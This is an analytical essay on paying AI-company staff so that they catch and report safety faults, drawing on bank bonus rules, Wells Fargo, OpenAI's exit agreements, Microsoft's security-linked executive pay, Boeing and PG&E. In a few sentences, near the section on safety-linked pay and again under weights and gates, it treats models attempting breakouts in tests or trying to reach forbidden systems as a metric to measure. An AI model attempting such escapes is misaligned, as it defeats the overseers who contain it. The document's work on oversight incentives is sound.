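Evidence from banks gives little reason to think that share ownership makes managers careful. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2015), in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, note that there is little evidence that banks did better when their top managers' interests were closer to those of shareholders. They cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), who found that bank chief executives held on to their shares through the 2008 crisis and lost enormous sums. These executives apparently didn't see the danger, and owning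 shares can only discourage people from taking risks they know about.

### Should risk evaluators be paid in cash?

An AI company's risk evaluators judge whether a model is safe to release. If they each hold $2 million in shares, blocking the early launch costs each of them $280,000 on average. Paying them entirely in cash would remove that cost.

The large AI companies could probably afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. Replacing $1 million a year in shares for each of 50 evaluators would cost $50 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Evaluators might ask for more than $1 million, though, because they would give up the chance to gain from a rise in the share price.

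A more serious objection is that shares make an evaluator's warning more convincing, since she loses money by giving it. Suppose 10 of 100 planned releases are dangerous. Evaluators with shares might warn about four of the dangerous releases and none of the safe ones. Evaluators paid in cash might warn about eight dangerous releases and 12 safe ones. The board would find that most warnings from the cash-paid evaluators were false, and it might start to ignore them.

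But a board that investigated every warning would catch four more dangerous releases and cause 12 unnecessary delays. Those delays are worth accepting if each lasts a few weeks and an accident could do lasting damage. Ideally, a board would also judge a warning by the evidence and not by what it cost the person who gave it. Boards under pressure may not, so the objection has some force.

Evaluators who hold the same shares as everyone else may also keep their colleagues' trust more easily. If the launch team sees them as outsiders with no money at stake, it may be slower to hand over logs or accept bad news.

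Deciding who counts as an evaluator is also hard. The engineer who found the three odd runs may have no formal say in the release, yet she knows more about those runs than anyone who does. If only formal evaluators are paid in cash, she still loses money by speaking up. Paying all technical staff in cash would solve this but cost far more. Paying only some of them in cash would make people reluctant to move into evaluation jobs.

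Evaluators switched from equity to cash pay may still own shares from earlier years. Unless the company buys those shares back, the switch would make little difference for a long time. The evaluators also still depend on their managers for promotion.

Two alternatives look less practical. A company could pay evaluators a large prize once events proved a warning right, but few people could work for years without a salary. A successful warning might also prevent the accident that would have proved it right. The company could also issue special shares that pay out only if its AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial, but somebody would have to decide when that had happened. Cash seems the best choice for the few people who can formally block a release, as long as the board takes their warnings seriously.

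### Fixed fees for Anthropic's trustees

Each trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair gets another $25,000. Financial Express reports that their pay can't depend on the company's profits or actions, and that they may not buy or hold its shares.

Under a policy from September 2026, directors who don't work for Anthropic will get $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares. The total, $425,000, is the same as the trust's chair receives, but more than three-quarters of it depends on the share price. A director with one year's award would gain $45,500 on average from the early launch in the example, while a trustee would gain nothing.

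Anthropic explains the difference by noting that directors usually answer to shareholders and often receive shares. The general public, unlike customers and suppliers, can't bargain with a company over the harm it causes them. Anthropic therefore wanted some people with power over the board to have no financial interest in the company's success.

The fees still tie trustees to Anthropic to some extent. The company funds the trust, and a trustee who wants to keep earning $400,000 a year has to stay on good terms with the people who decide on her reappointment. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke's appointment.

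The trustees also have little direct part in launch decisions. They elect most of the directors and advise the board, but Anthropic does not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Fixed fees may well make the trustees' judgement more independent, but the people who judge each release hold shares.

### How deferral, malus and clawback work

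Vesting usually pays people for staying. Deferral pays them for work they have already done, but only after a delay in which problems can come to light. Malus means cancelling deferred pay before the employee receives it, and clawback means taking back pay she has already received. Suppose a launch manager earns a $100,000 bonus for a release in January 2027:

1. In January 2027, the company pays her $40,000 and holds back $60,000.
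2. It pays her $15,000 of that each January from 2028 to 2031, unless it has found a problem.
3. In June 2029, an investigator discovers that she hid three odd test runs from the board. She has received $70,000 by then.
4. The company uses malus to cancel the remaining $30,000.
5. It uses clawback to demand the $70,000 back.

Malus is much easier to enforce than clawback because the company still has the money. To recover the $70,000, the company may have to sue, and she may have already spent it. Hoffmann and colleagues treat clawback as equivalent to deferral only while the employee can't spend the money.

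A longer delay gives the company more information but makes the bonus worth less to the employee. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out the best time to pay given this trade-off. For example, suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of a serious incident if its developer was careful, and 10% if she was careless. Being careful costs her $10,000. The company pays a single bonus after t years if there has been no incident.

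The developer would want 15% more to wait a year for her money, while the company can borrow at 5%. If she doesn't mind risk, the expected cost to the company in today's money of the smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile is:

10,000 × (1.15/1.05)^t / (1 − (0.90/0.98)^t)

The numerator of the fraction grows with t because she dislikes waiting, and the denominator also grows because a longer clean record is better evidence of care.

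| Years until payment | How much care raises her chance of the bonus | Smallest bonus that works | Expected cost to the company today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 points | $143,800 | $134,200 |
| 3 | 21 points | $71,700 | $58,300 |
| 5 | 31 points | $64,200 | $45,400 |
| 8 | 42 points | $72,800 | $41,900 |
| 10 | 47 points | $86,400 | $43,300 |

Waiting eight years is cheapest here, but most of the saving comes in the first five. If she wanted 25% more for each year's delay, the best time to pay would be after about five years.

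Hoffmann and colleagues show that a company that has to match a rival's offer may do best with two payments, an early one to make the job attractive and a later one that depends on what has come to light since. They find that pay should generally come sooner when people have better alternatives, as AI engineers do. If the employee also dislikes risk, the company should spread the payments over more dates.

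This assumes that pay can't go below zero, so the most an employee can lose is the sum the company holds back. That is a severe limit when accidents are rare. To cancel the shareholder's expected gain of $280,000 from the early launch, the company would need to hold back a further $5.6 million, which she would lose if the accident happened, at a probability of 5%. If only 70% of accidents came to light before the company paid her, it would need to hold back $8 million.

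### What happened when regulators made banks defer bonuses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many bankers earned bonuses on deals that later went bad. British regulators responded by making banks defer part of their bonuses for three to seven years and allow clawback for seven to ten years. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) reports that the rules covered 1,746 people at Barclays.

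In October 2025, the regulators cut the longest wait for a senior banker's full bonus from eight years to four and allowed payments to start after one year instead of three, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). They also reduced the amount that banks must defer. For a senior banker with a £1 million bonus, the bank previously had to defer £600,000. It must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, for a total of £468,000.

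The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, looked at how long it took to discover the bad results of risky decisions. Its *PS21/25* (2025) reports that 70% were discovered within four years, but fewer than half within three. This is a good reason to reject the three-year period that one respondent wanted. It also means the other 30% appeared after the new four-year minimum would have ended. For those, banks must rely on clawback or on cutting other pay the banker hasn't yet received. The regulators also expect banks to freeze payments to anyone under investigation.

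Nobody has published similar figures for AI, so an AI company that copied the banks' four-year period would be guessing. Millions of people may use a new model within weeks, so many faults should appear faster than a bad loan does. Other failures, such as the theft of a model's code by someone who uses it quietly, could take longer to discover.

Deferral rules may also change pay in ways regulators don't want. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that shareholders set bankers' pay, and those who want risky lending can respond to a rule on bonuses by changing salaries or the size of the bonus. The regulators gave a similar reason for their 2025 reform. They hope it will reverse a shift towards fixed pay, which a bank can't easily cut after a failure.

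In this theory, a moderate deferral period reliably makes bankers more careful only if they have good job offers elsewhere, and a very long period always backfires. That is encouraging for moderate deferral at AI companies, whose engineers have such offers. But the theory is about rules that governments impose, and its authors would rather make shareholders bear more of the losses. A bank can do this by funding itself with more shareholders' money and less debt. For an AI company, the closest equivalent might be a duty to pay for the harm its models cause, with enough insurance to cover it.

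*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* is closer to the engineer's situation because it gives the banker two tasks, winning business and being diligent. Suppose an AI company pays a $50,000 launch bonus on the day of release, and a new rule forces it to wait three years. Since the company has to wait anyway, it may as well pay only if there has been no serious incident, so the bonus also rewards safety. But the rule can backfire with a safety tester who has no launch bonus and may already have a well-timed reward for careful work. A longer wait only makes it more expensive to reward her for being careful, so the company may settle for less care.

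Direct evidence is scarce. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) found that British banks posed less risk to the wider financial system after the pay rules of 2010, but that more of their chief executives left by choice. Banks also faced stricter rules on borrowing in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in risk came from the pay rules.

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) gives a cleaner measure of how delaying pay weakens incentives. In the experiment, loan officers in India judged past loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Strong rewards for good decisions made the officers examine applications more carefully, but the effect was weaker when the rewards were paid three months later. The delay revealed nothing new about the loans, so it weakened the incentive without any benefit.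 A company that defers a bonus without using the time to look for problems would do the same.

### The US rule and the Wells Fargo recoveries

A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 requires listed companies that correct their accounts to recover some executive pay from the three years before the correction. If an executive received $1 million but would have received $700,000 on the corrected figures, the company must take back $300,000, even if the error wasn't the executive's fault.

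It applies only to pay that depended on financial results or the share price. It doesn't cover awards that vest with time alone, so Anthropic probably couldn't use it to recover most of its leaders' share units.

Boards can go further if their contracts allow it, as the US bank Wells Fargo did. Under pressure to sell, its employees opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. John Stumpf, the chief executive, gave up $69 million, and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, gave up $66 million, according to figures in Fortune (2017). The D&O Diary (2017) reports that recoveries from former officials came to more than $180 million.

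Much of the pay Wells Fargo took from its executives was malus, the cancellation of pay they had not yet received, although many reports called it clawback. Stumpf first lost $41 million in unvested shares. The board clawed back another $28 million from him in April 2017, but it took $47 million from Tolstedt by cancelling her stock options (Keller 2017, *Wells Fargo Board Blames Ex-CEO, Other Exec for Much of Fake Account*).

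Wells Fargo's recoveries came very late. According to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, the abuses went back to 2002, and the board says it learned only in September 2016, when the authorities announced a $185 million fine, that the bank had fired 5,300 employees over them in five years. A four-year deferral would have paid out the bonuses from the early years long before anyone tried to withhold them.

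Senior managers also kept the board from acting sooner. Keller writes that they treated the fired employees as rogues and played down how many there were when directors asked. The power to recover pay was of little use until outsiders exposed the problem. An AI company's board would be in the same position if everything it knew about odd test runs came from managers who could lose their bonuses because of those runs.

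### How OpenAI's exit agreements kept people quiet

A company can also use clawback against people who report hazards. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

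Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity.

The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee with $2 million in vested equity who saw a 10% chance of losing it would expect criticizing the company to cost her $200,000. People who had just left a safety team were among those best able to warn the public, and the agreement gave them a strong reason not to.

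OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the first report. It told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless that promise was mutual. In June, it said it would treat current and former employees alike when it arranged share sales. Former staff still depend on those sales because OpenAI remains unlisted.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. It said it was removing these promises from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

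Two later changes affect what people risk by leaving or speaking up. OpenAI decided to let new employees' equity vest from the start, which Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, attributes to competition for talent. California's SB 53 law, which took effect in January 2026, bars AI developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities.

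A safety clawback would give companies a new reason to keep a claim on former employees' money. If the contract allowed recovery for "conduct harmful to the company", managers could use it against an engineer who told METR about three odd test runs. This would be much harder if the contract allowed recovery only from people who had hidden or falsified test results.

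## How companies build safety-linked pay schemes

Microsoft is the clearest example of a large AI company that ties part of its leaders' pay to security results. Its proxy statements, which listed companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, show much of how the scheme works and how little of the pay depends on security.

### Two break-ins and a promise about pay

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to break into email accounts, including the US commerce secretary's. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Late that year, a Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account and then read the emails of senior Microsoft leaders.

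The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the first attack. In April 2024, it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and had an inadequate security culture. A month later, Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, promised in *Security above all else* to base part of the senior leadership team's pay on progress towards security plans and milestones.

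Many of Bell's goals concern coverage. For example, Microsoft would protect 100% of user accounts with sign-in methods that resist phishing, and keep 100% of its security logs for at least two years. Such goals are easy to measure, but the percentage depends on what somebody puts on the list. A team that protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts scores 99%. If the other ten are old test accounts and the team leaves them off the list, it scores 100%, even though a hacker can still get in through any of them. Bell's goals also include complete inventories of software and equipment, which would help if someone outside the team checked them.

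Microsoft soon extended the idea beyond its leaders. In August 2024, its head of human resources, Kathleen Hogan, told employees that security would become a core priority in everyone's performance review. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024 describes security as "a dimension of rewards decisions across the Company". This covers the engineers who write the code, but it depends on their managers' judgement, so a manager who mostly rewards product launches can cancel out the incentive.

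### Nadella asks for a smaller bonus

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a target bonus of $7.5 million for the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. Financial results determined 70% of it and scored 138.08% of target. The other 30% depended on his operational performance, which the board scored at 151.67%. With these scores, he would have received $10.66 million, 42% above target, in the year of the Midnight Blizzard attack and the review board's report.

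Nadella asked the directors to pay him less than these results would have earned him, to reflect his personal accountability for security. Microsoft's compensation committee, the group of directors that oversees executive pay, writes that the board agreed and paid him $5.2 million, though it still considered his leadership exceptional.

The request cost Nadella about $5.5 million, or 6.5% of the roughly $84.6 million he would otherwise have received that year. His total pay still rose from $48.5 million to $79.1 million because of his stock awards. The penalty was much larger than any that the scheme Microsoft introduced afterwards was likely to impose, but it depended entirely on his willingness to ask for it.

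### What security was worth in 2025

For fiscal 2025, Microsoft made security a separate part of the bonus. According to GeekWire, this was the first time the company had used security as a measure in executive pay, and it did so partly to appease regulators and lawmakers. The table shows how Microsoft calculated Nadella's payment. Each score could be as high as 200%.

| Part of the bonus | Weight | Target | Score | Payment |
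| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial results | 70% | $5,250,000 | 117% | $6,142,500 |
| Security | 10% | $750,000 | 140% | $1,050,000 |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | $750,000 | 160% | $1,200,000 |
| Culture | 10% | $750,000 | 155% | $1,162,500 |
| Total | 100% | $7,500,000 | 127.4% | $9,555,000 |

His total pay that year was $96.5 million, according to the German article *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, and the security payment was about 1.1% of it. A security score of zero would have cost him $1.05 million, less than a fifth of what he had voluntarily given up the year before.

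Nadella's stock awards were worth far more, and they depended on revenue growth and the share price. Growth in Azure and Microsoft's other cloud services determined 35% of the basic payout. In fiscal 2025, that revenue grew by 34.58% against a target of 36.76%, which reduced the payout on this measure to 85.52%. Each missing point of growth reduced that payout by about 6.6 points. Each year's results count for a third of each of three overlapping awards, which each had a target of $50 million. At the share prices when Nadella received the awards, one more point of growth would have been worth about $1.16 million to him, which is more than he earned for the whole of security.

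The independent directors set his security score after considering his self-evaluation and comments from senior executives. To support the score of 140%, they cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, progress on all six parts of the company's plan, a new programme with European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Most of these are activities rather than results, and some, such as the help for hospitals, do little to protect Microsoft's own systems. The directors also appear to have cited the same European programme in support of his culture score.

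Microsoft publishes the threshold, target and maximum for Azure's growth, but not for security. Shareholders can therefore see why the payout for Azure's growth was 85.52%, but not why the payout for security was 140% instead of 90%. Nadella's overall operational score was 151.67% in both years, so the new category made no difference to it.

The other four executives whose pay Microsoft discloses have a larger share of their bonus, 50%, tied to operational performance, which includes security. But the compensation committee publishes only one combined score for each executive. Three scored 156.67%. Takeshi Numoto, the head of marketing, scored 140%, and the published reasons for his score mention security only in connection with marketing to customers. None of the four runs the company's main engineering teams, so outsiders can't see how much security affects the pay of the executives who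 run them.

Nadella's pay package fell by about 6% to $90.6 million in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, cites a report that a 5% drop in Xbox content revenue reduced Nadella's cash bonus. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* adds that Microsoft's other businesses met or beat their targets. Neither article mentions Nadella's security score.

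### Did the scheme make Microsoft more secure?

Microsoft made some of the progress before it linked pay to security. It had launched its security programme six months before Bell announced the link. By the time of the announcement, it had removed 730,000 outdated or substandard apps and required a second proof of identity across more than a million of its internal cloud environments.

When Microsoft introduced the pay scheme, senior leaders also began reviewing progress every week and the board every quarter, and new deputy security chiefs worked with the engineering teams. Any of these changes, or the very large number of engineers, could explain later improvements. Microsoft also applied the scheme to all its senior leaders at once, so nobody can compare them with similar leaders who weren't covered.

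The number of breaches isn't a reliable test either. In July 2025, just after the fiscal year for which Nadella scored 140% on security, hackers broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. The Dutch security firm Eye Security counted about 400 victims. These breaches don't prove that the score was too high, because the flawed code may have been much older than the scheme. A year without a known breach would be equally hard to interpret, since hackers may have got in without anyone noticing.

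The scheme probably made security more prominent in discussions among Microsoft's leaders. The money is much less likely to have changed Nadella's decisions, because he stood to gain much more from cloud growth. The effect on ordinary engineers could be larger if a poor security review can keep them from being promoted, but Microsoft has published no figures on that.

An AI company would also find it harder to choose its milestones. Security experts broadly agree that old, unprotected accounts are dangerous, so removing them is worth paying for. Nobody knows which steps reliably stop a model from trying to reach a forbidden system.

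### Boeing and a Californian power company

Boeing gave safety a much larger weight. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight, and two months later Boeing changed the bonus plan for its managers and non-union staff. Financial results had determined 75% of the bonus and operational goals the other 25%. In the commercial aircraft division, Boeing raised the operational share to 60% and limited those goals to safety and quality. Its defence and services divisions kept the old split but limited their operational goals in the same way.

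Combining safety and quality makes sense for aircraft, since a badly fitted panel is a failure of both, but it can hide which of the two improved. The plan also left out the machinists who assemble the aircraft, because they belong to a union and have a separate bonus scheme.

In 2018, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the Californian power company, based half of its annual bonus on safety. One measure was how quickly crews responded to reports of gas leaks. That November, an ageing part on one of its power lines failed and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Response times for gas leaks reveal little about the condition of power lines, so PG&E had a similar problem to BP at Texas City, even though safety made up half of its bonus.

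Both companies' bonuses fell after these disasters because somebody overrode the formula. PG&E cancelled its 2018 bonuses. Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, declined a 2023 bonus with a target of about $2.8 million, though his total pay for the year rose to $32.8 million. Nadella's cut was also made outside the formula. Transocean, by contrast, mostly followed its formula after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

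An AI company's board would probably face pressure to withhold bonuses after a disaster, whatever the terms of the pay scheme. This gives executives some reason to be careful even without a safety bonus. But it does little about faults that never become public, and staff can't know in advance what the board will decide.

### Do safety goals in executive pay reduce accidents?

There is little evidence on whether safety-linked pay prevents serious accidents, partly because these are too rare for researchers to compare companies with and without such pay. The best-known studies cover environmental and social goals in general. *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) followed large US companies from 2004 to 2013 and found that after companies added such goals to executive pay, their polluting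 emissions fell and their market value rose.

This is encouraging, but a company that already plans to cut its emissions may be more willing to reward executives for doing so. Emissions are also easier to manage than rare accidents, because a factory produces them every day and the company can measure them.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) are more sceptical. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, they examined the pay plans of the roughly 100 largest US companies and concluded that outsiders can seldom tell whether such goals create a useful incentive. Microsoft's unexplained 140% is an example.

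Research suggests that financial targets can compete with safety goals. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that injury rates were higher at US companies that only just met stock analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Caskey and Ozel link this to heavier workloads and spending cuts. An AI company about to miss a launch target might put similar pressure on its engineers.

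Publishing safety results might improve safety even without a bonus. A 2010 US law required listed mining companies to include their mine safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already published them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) found that injuries fell by 13% and inspectors' citations by 11%, relative to mines whose owners the law did not cover. Companies might have underreported injuries, but that would not have reduced the inspectors' citations. An AI company's board could try publishing the number of attempted breakouts in its quarterly report before tying bonuses to it.

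### Who should be covered?

A company must first decide whose pay will depend on safety. If the scheme covers only safety staff, everyone else still earns more by shipping quickly, and the safety staff gain from findings that cost their colleagues money. If it covers only the chief executive, an engineer who sees odd results in three runs may never notice the scheme.

Companies should probably introduce safety-linked pay first for the managers who set launch dates and decide how much time and computing power testing gets. An engineer can't give herself four more weeks for testing, however large her bonus. But these managers also tend to hold the most shares, so the company may have to tie their stock awards to safety results.

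Extending safety-linked pay to engineers makes sense if their own work affects the measure used. For example, part of an engineer's bonus could depend on how well she investigates odd runs, but not on whether the finished model causes an accident.

### What happens when a team shares the reward

Safety results usually come from a team, and sharing the reward weakens each member's incentive. If N people split a reward equally, each gets 1/N of what her own work adds to it. In the earlier one-task model, this lowers her effort from b/c to b/(N·c).

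Suppose investigating the three odd runs would add $20,000 to a team's safety bonus and take $3,000 worth of the engineer's effort. In a team of five, her share is $4,000, so she gains by doing the work. In a team of ten, her share is only $2,000, so she is better off not doing it, even though her colleagues would together gain $18,000. The company could restore her incentive by paying each of the ten members the full $20,000, but that would cost it $200,000.

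*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) shows that no way of dividing a team's whole output among its members gives all of them the right incentive. One solution is for an outsider to pay the team only if it reaches a target and keep the money otherwise. Each member could then lose her whole bonus by being careless. But when luck affects the result, the team can miss the target even if nobody was careless.

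Teams sometimes do better than this arithmetic suggests. In 1995, Continental Airlines promised each of its 35,000 hourly employees $65 for every month in which the airline ranked near the top for punctuality. One person's share of any improvement was negligible. *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (Knez and Simester, 2001) found that punctuality improved anyway, and more so where Continental's own staff handled the flights than where contractors did. Knez and Simester think employees pushed each other to work harder, since people who load the same aircraft can see who is slow.

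Engineers see much less of each other's testing, so peer pressure would probably work less well, and it could discourage people from reporting faults. A team bonus suits shared work that everyone can see, such as building better logging tools, while individual reviews suit investigations that one person carries out.

### How heavily should safety count?

Companies could measure safety in any of the ways discussed earlier, but even a very good measure has little effect if its weight is small. Suppose each engineer has a target bonus of $100,000, based on a delivery score and a safety score. If the team releases on Monday, it scores 120% for delivery and 50% for safety. If it takes four more weeks to investigate the odd runs and fix the cause, delivery falls to 95% and safety rises to 100%.

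With a safety weight of 20%, each point of safety is worth $200 and each point of delivery $800. An engineer who waits gains $10,000 for safety but loses $20,000 for delivery, so she still earns $10,000 more by releasing on Monday. She could even score zero for safety and earn her full target bonus by scoring 125% for delivery.

Let w be the weight of safety. Waiting raises the bonus if w·50 is greater than (1 − w)·25, so w must be above one-third. Boeing's 60% is well above that, and Microsoft's 10% is well below it. The required weight depends on how much a delay hurts the delivery score, so a company should calculate it from the decisions it wants to change. The company also has to include the effect on shares and promotion, which could push the required weight well above one-third.

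Luck and gaming also do more harm when a poor safety measure has a large weight in pay. A company that has only a poor measure may do better to reduce the bonus for delivery, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests.

### Weights, modifiers and gates

A company can combine the two scores in other ways. Under a modifier, the safety result multiplies the rest of the bonus. Under a safety gate, nobody receives a bonus unless the safety score reaches a minimum. Microsoft uses a modifier, though not for security. It multiplies executives' stock awards by 0.75 to 1.5, depending on how its shareholders' returns compare with those of other large companies. For the award that ended in 2025, the result on its other measures was 107.68%, and a modifier of 1.5 raised the payout to 161.52%.

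If Microsoft used security in the same way, the lowest modifier would cut a $50 million award by $12.5 million, almost 17 times Nadella's target payment for security. The form of a scheme and the pay it applies to can therefore matter more than the percentage a company announces.

For the engineer's team, suppose the modifier is 0.6 plus 0.4 times the safety score. A score of 50% gives a modifier of 0.8 and a score of 100% gives 1. The gate is at 70%. On Monday's scores, she would earn:

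- with a 20% safety weight, 0.8·$120,000 + 0.2·$50,000 = $106,000
- with the modifier, 0.8·$120,000 = $96,000
- with the gate, nothing

Without any safety-linked pay, she would earn $120,000.

These figures assume the team reports all three odd runs as failures. If her manager classed one as a fault in the test environment, the safety score might rise from 50% to 75% without any change in the model. The table compares this relabelling with an honest release on Monday and with waiting four weeks.

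| Form | Release on Monday | Relabel one run and release | Wait four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery only | $120,000 | $120,000 | $95,000 |
| 20% safety weight | $106,000 | $111,000 | $96,000 |
| 60% safety weight | $78,000 | $93,000 | $98,000 |
| Modifier | $96,000 | $108,000 | $95,000 |
| Gate at 70% | $0 | $120,000 | $95,000 |

Because the 20% weight has no threshold, it mainly gives the team an incentive to trade safety for delivery. Relabelling a run earns each engineer only $5,000, a fairly weak incentive. But waiting loses her $10,000, so her best-paid honest option is to release a model with an unexplained fault.

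The modifier almost removes the cost of waiting. It also multiplies a bonus that grows with delivery, so a point of safety is worth $480 if the team delivers at 120% but only $240 at 60%. A team whose launch has already failed therefore has less reason to look after safety, which might matter if its older models are still in use.

Many modifiers change in steps at threshold scores. If the modifier were 0.8 for safety scores below 70% and 1 for scores of 70% or higher, a team at 69% would gain $24,000 per person from one more point. The team would probably look for the easiest way to get that point, such as rerunning a test it had narrowly failed. A modifier that rises smoothly with the score avoids this.

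The gate creates the strongest incentive to wait, but an even stronger one to relabel. Going from 69% to 70% is worth $120,000 to each member of the team, and any improvement beyond that is worth nothing. A team at 30% in November may decide that it can't reach 70% by the end of the year and stop trying.

The 60% weight is the only scheme in the table in which waiting pays better than relabelling. If someone outside the launch team decides what counts as a failure, the team can no longer relabel, and the gate gives it by far the strongest incentive to wait. A gate therefore depends more than the other forms on an independent scorer.

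Boards may also hesitate to enforce a gate. If a team of 50 misses it by one point, the company has to withhold $6 million and risk losing engineers to a rival. Staff who expect the board to make an exception will ignore the gate. Smaller penalties are more credible because the company risks less by enforcing them.

After wildfires in the state, California passed a law in 2019 that sets conditions for power companies to obtain a safety certificate. One condition is that executives' incentive pay promotes safety. One approach suggested in the law is to base all of this pay on safety and cancel it if the company causes a catastrophic wildfire that kills someone.

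Such disasters are rare, so a gate of that kind does as little to change everyday decisions as a bonus for years without an incident. But it would stop a company from paying large bonuses after a disaster, as Transocean did. That may be reason enough to have one for a chief executive, whose bonus is much larger and whose decisions affect the risk more.

A company could reasonably combine these forms. It could use a large weight or a smooth modifier for common results, such as attempted breakouts in tests, and have outsiders score them. It could use a gate for conduct that staff fully control, such as hiding a test result.

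### Making it safe to report a fault

A person who reports a fault can reduce everyone's bonus, including her own, so the scheme has to treat reported faults differently from hidden ones. Suppose the safety weight is 20%, any known fault deducts ten points, and a hidden fault has a 30% chance of being discovered before the company pays the bonus. Reporting a fault then costs an engineer $2,000, while hiding it costs her $600 on average, so she has a financial reason to keep quiet.

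Now suppose the company deducts five points for a fault that staff report promptly and 50 for one that somebody else discovers. Reporting a fault costs her $1,000, and hiding it costs $3,000 on average. More generally, staff lose less by reporting only if the penalty for a reported fault is smaller than the penalty for a hidden fault multiplied by the chance of discovery. If that chance is only 5%, even a 50-point penalty for hiding costs her $500 on average, so the company has to remove the penalty for reporting or audit more logs.

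Reducing the penalty for honest reports may not be enough if the scheme has a gate. If her report takes the team below the gate, she loses $120,000 for certain. If she hides the fault, she has a 70% chance of losing nothing and can't lose more than the same $120,000, so no penalty within the bonus scheme can make reporting worthwhile. A fault reported promptly should therefore never trigger the gate.

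A careless team could abuse this protection by releasing a model full of faults and then reporting them to avoid any penalty. The company can limit that by protecting the reporter's pay in full while reducing the bonus of the manager who approved the release. It could also protect only reports made before the release. The engineer could then report the three odd runs on Friday without risking her bonus, and her manager would lose money if he went ahead on Monday without finding out what caused them.
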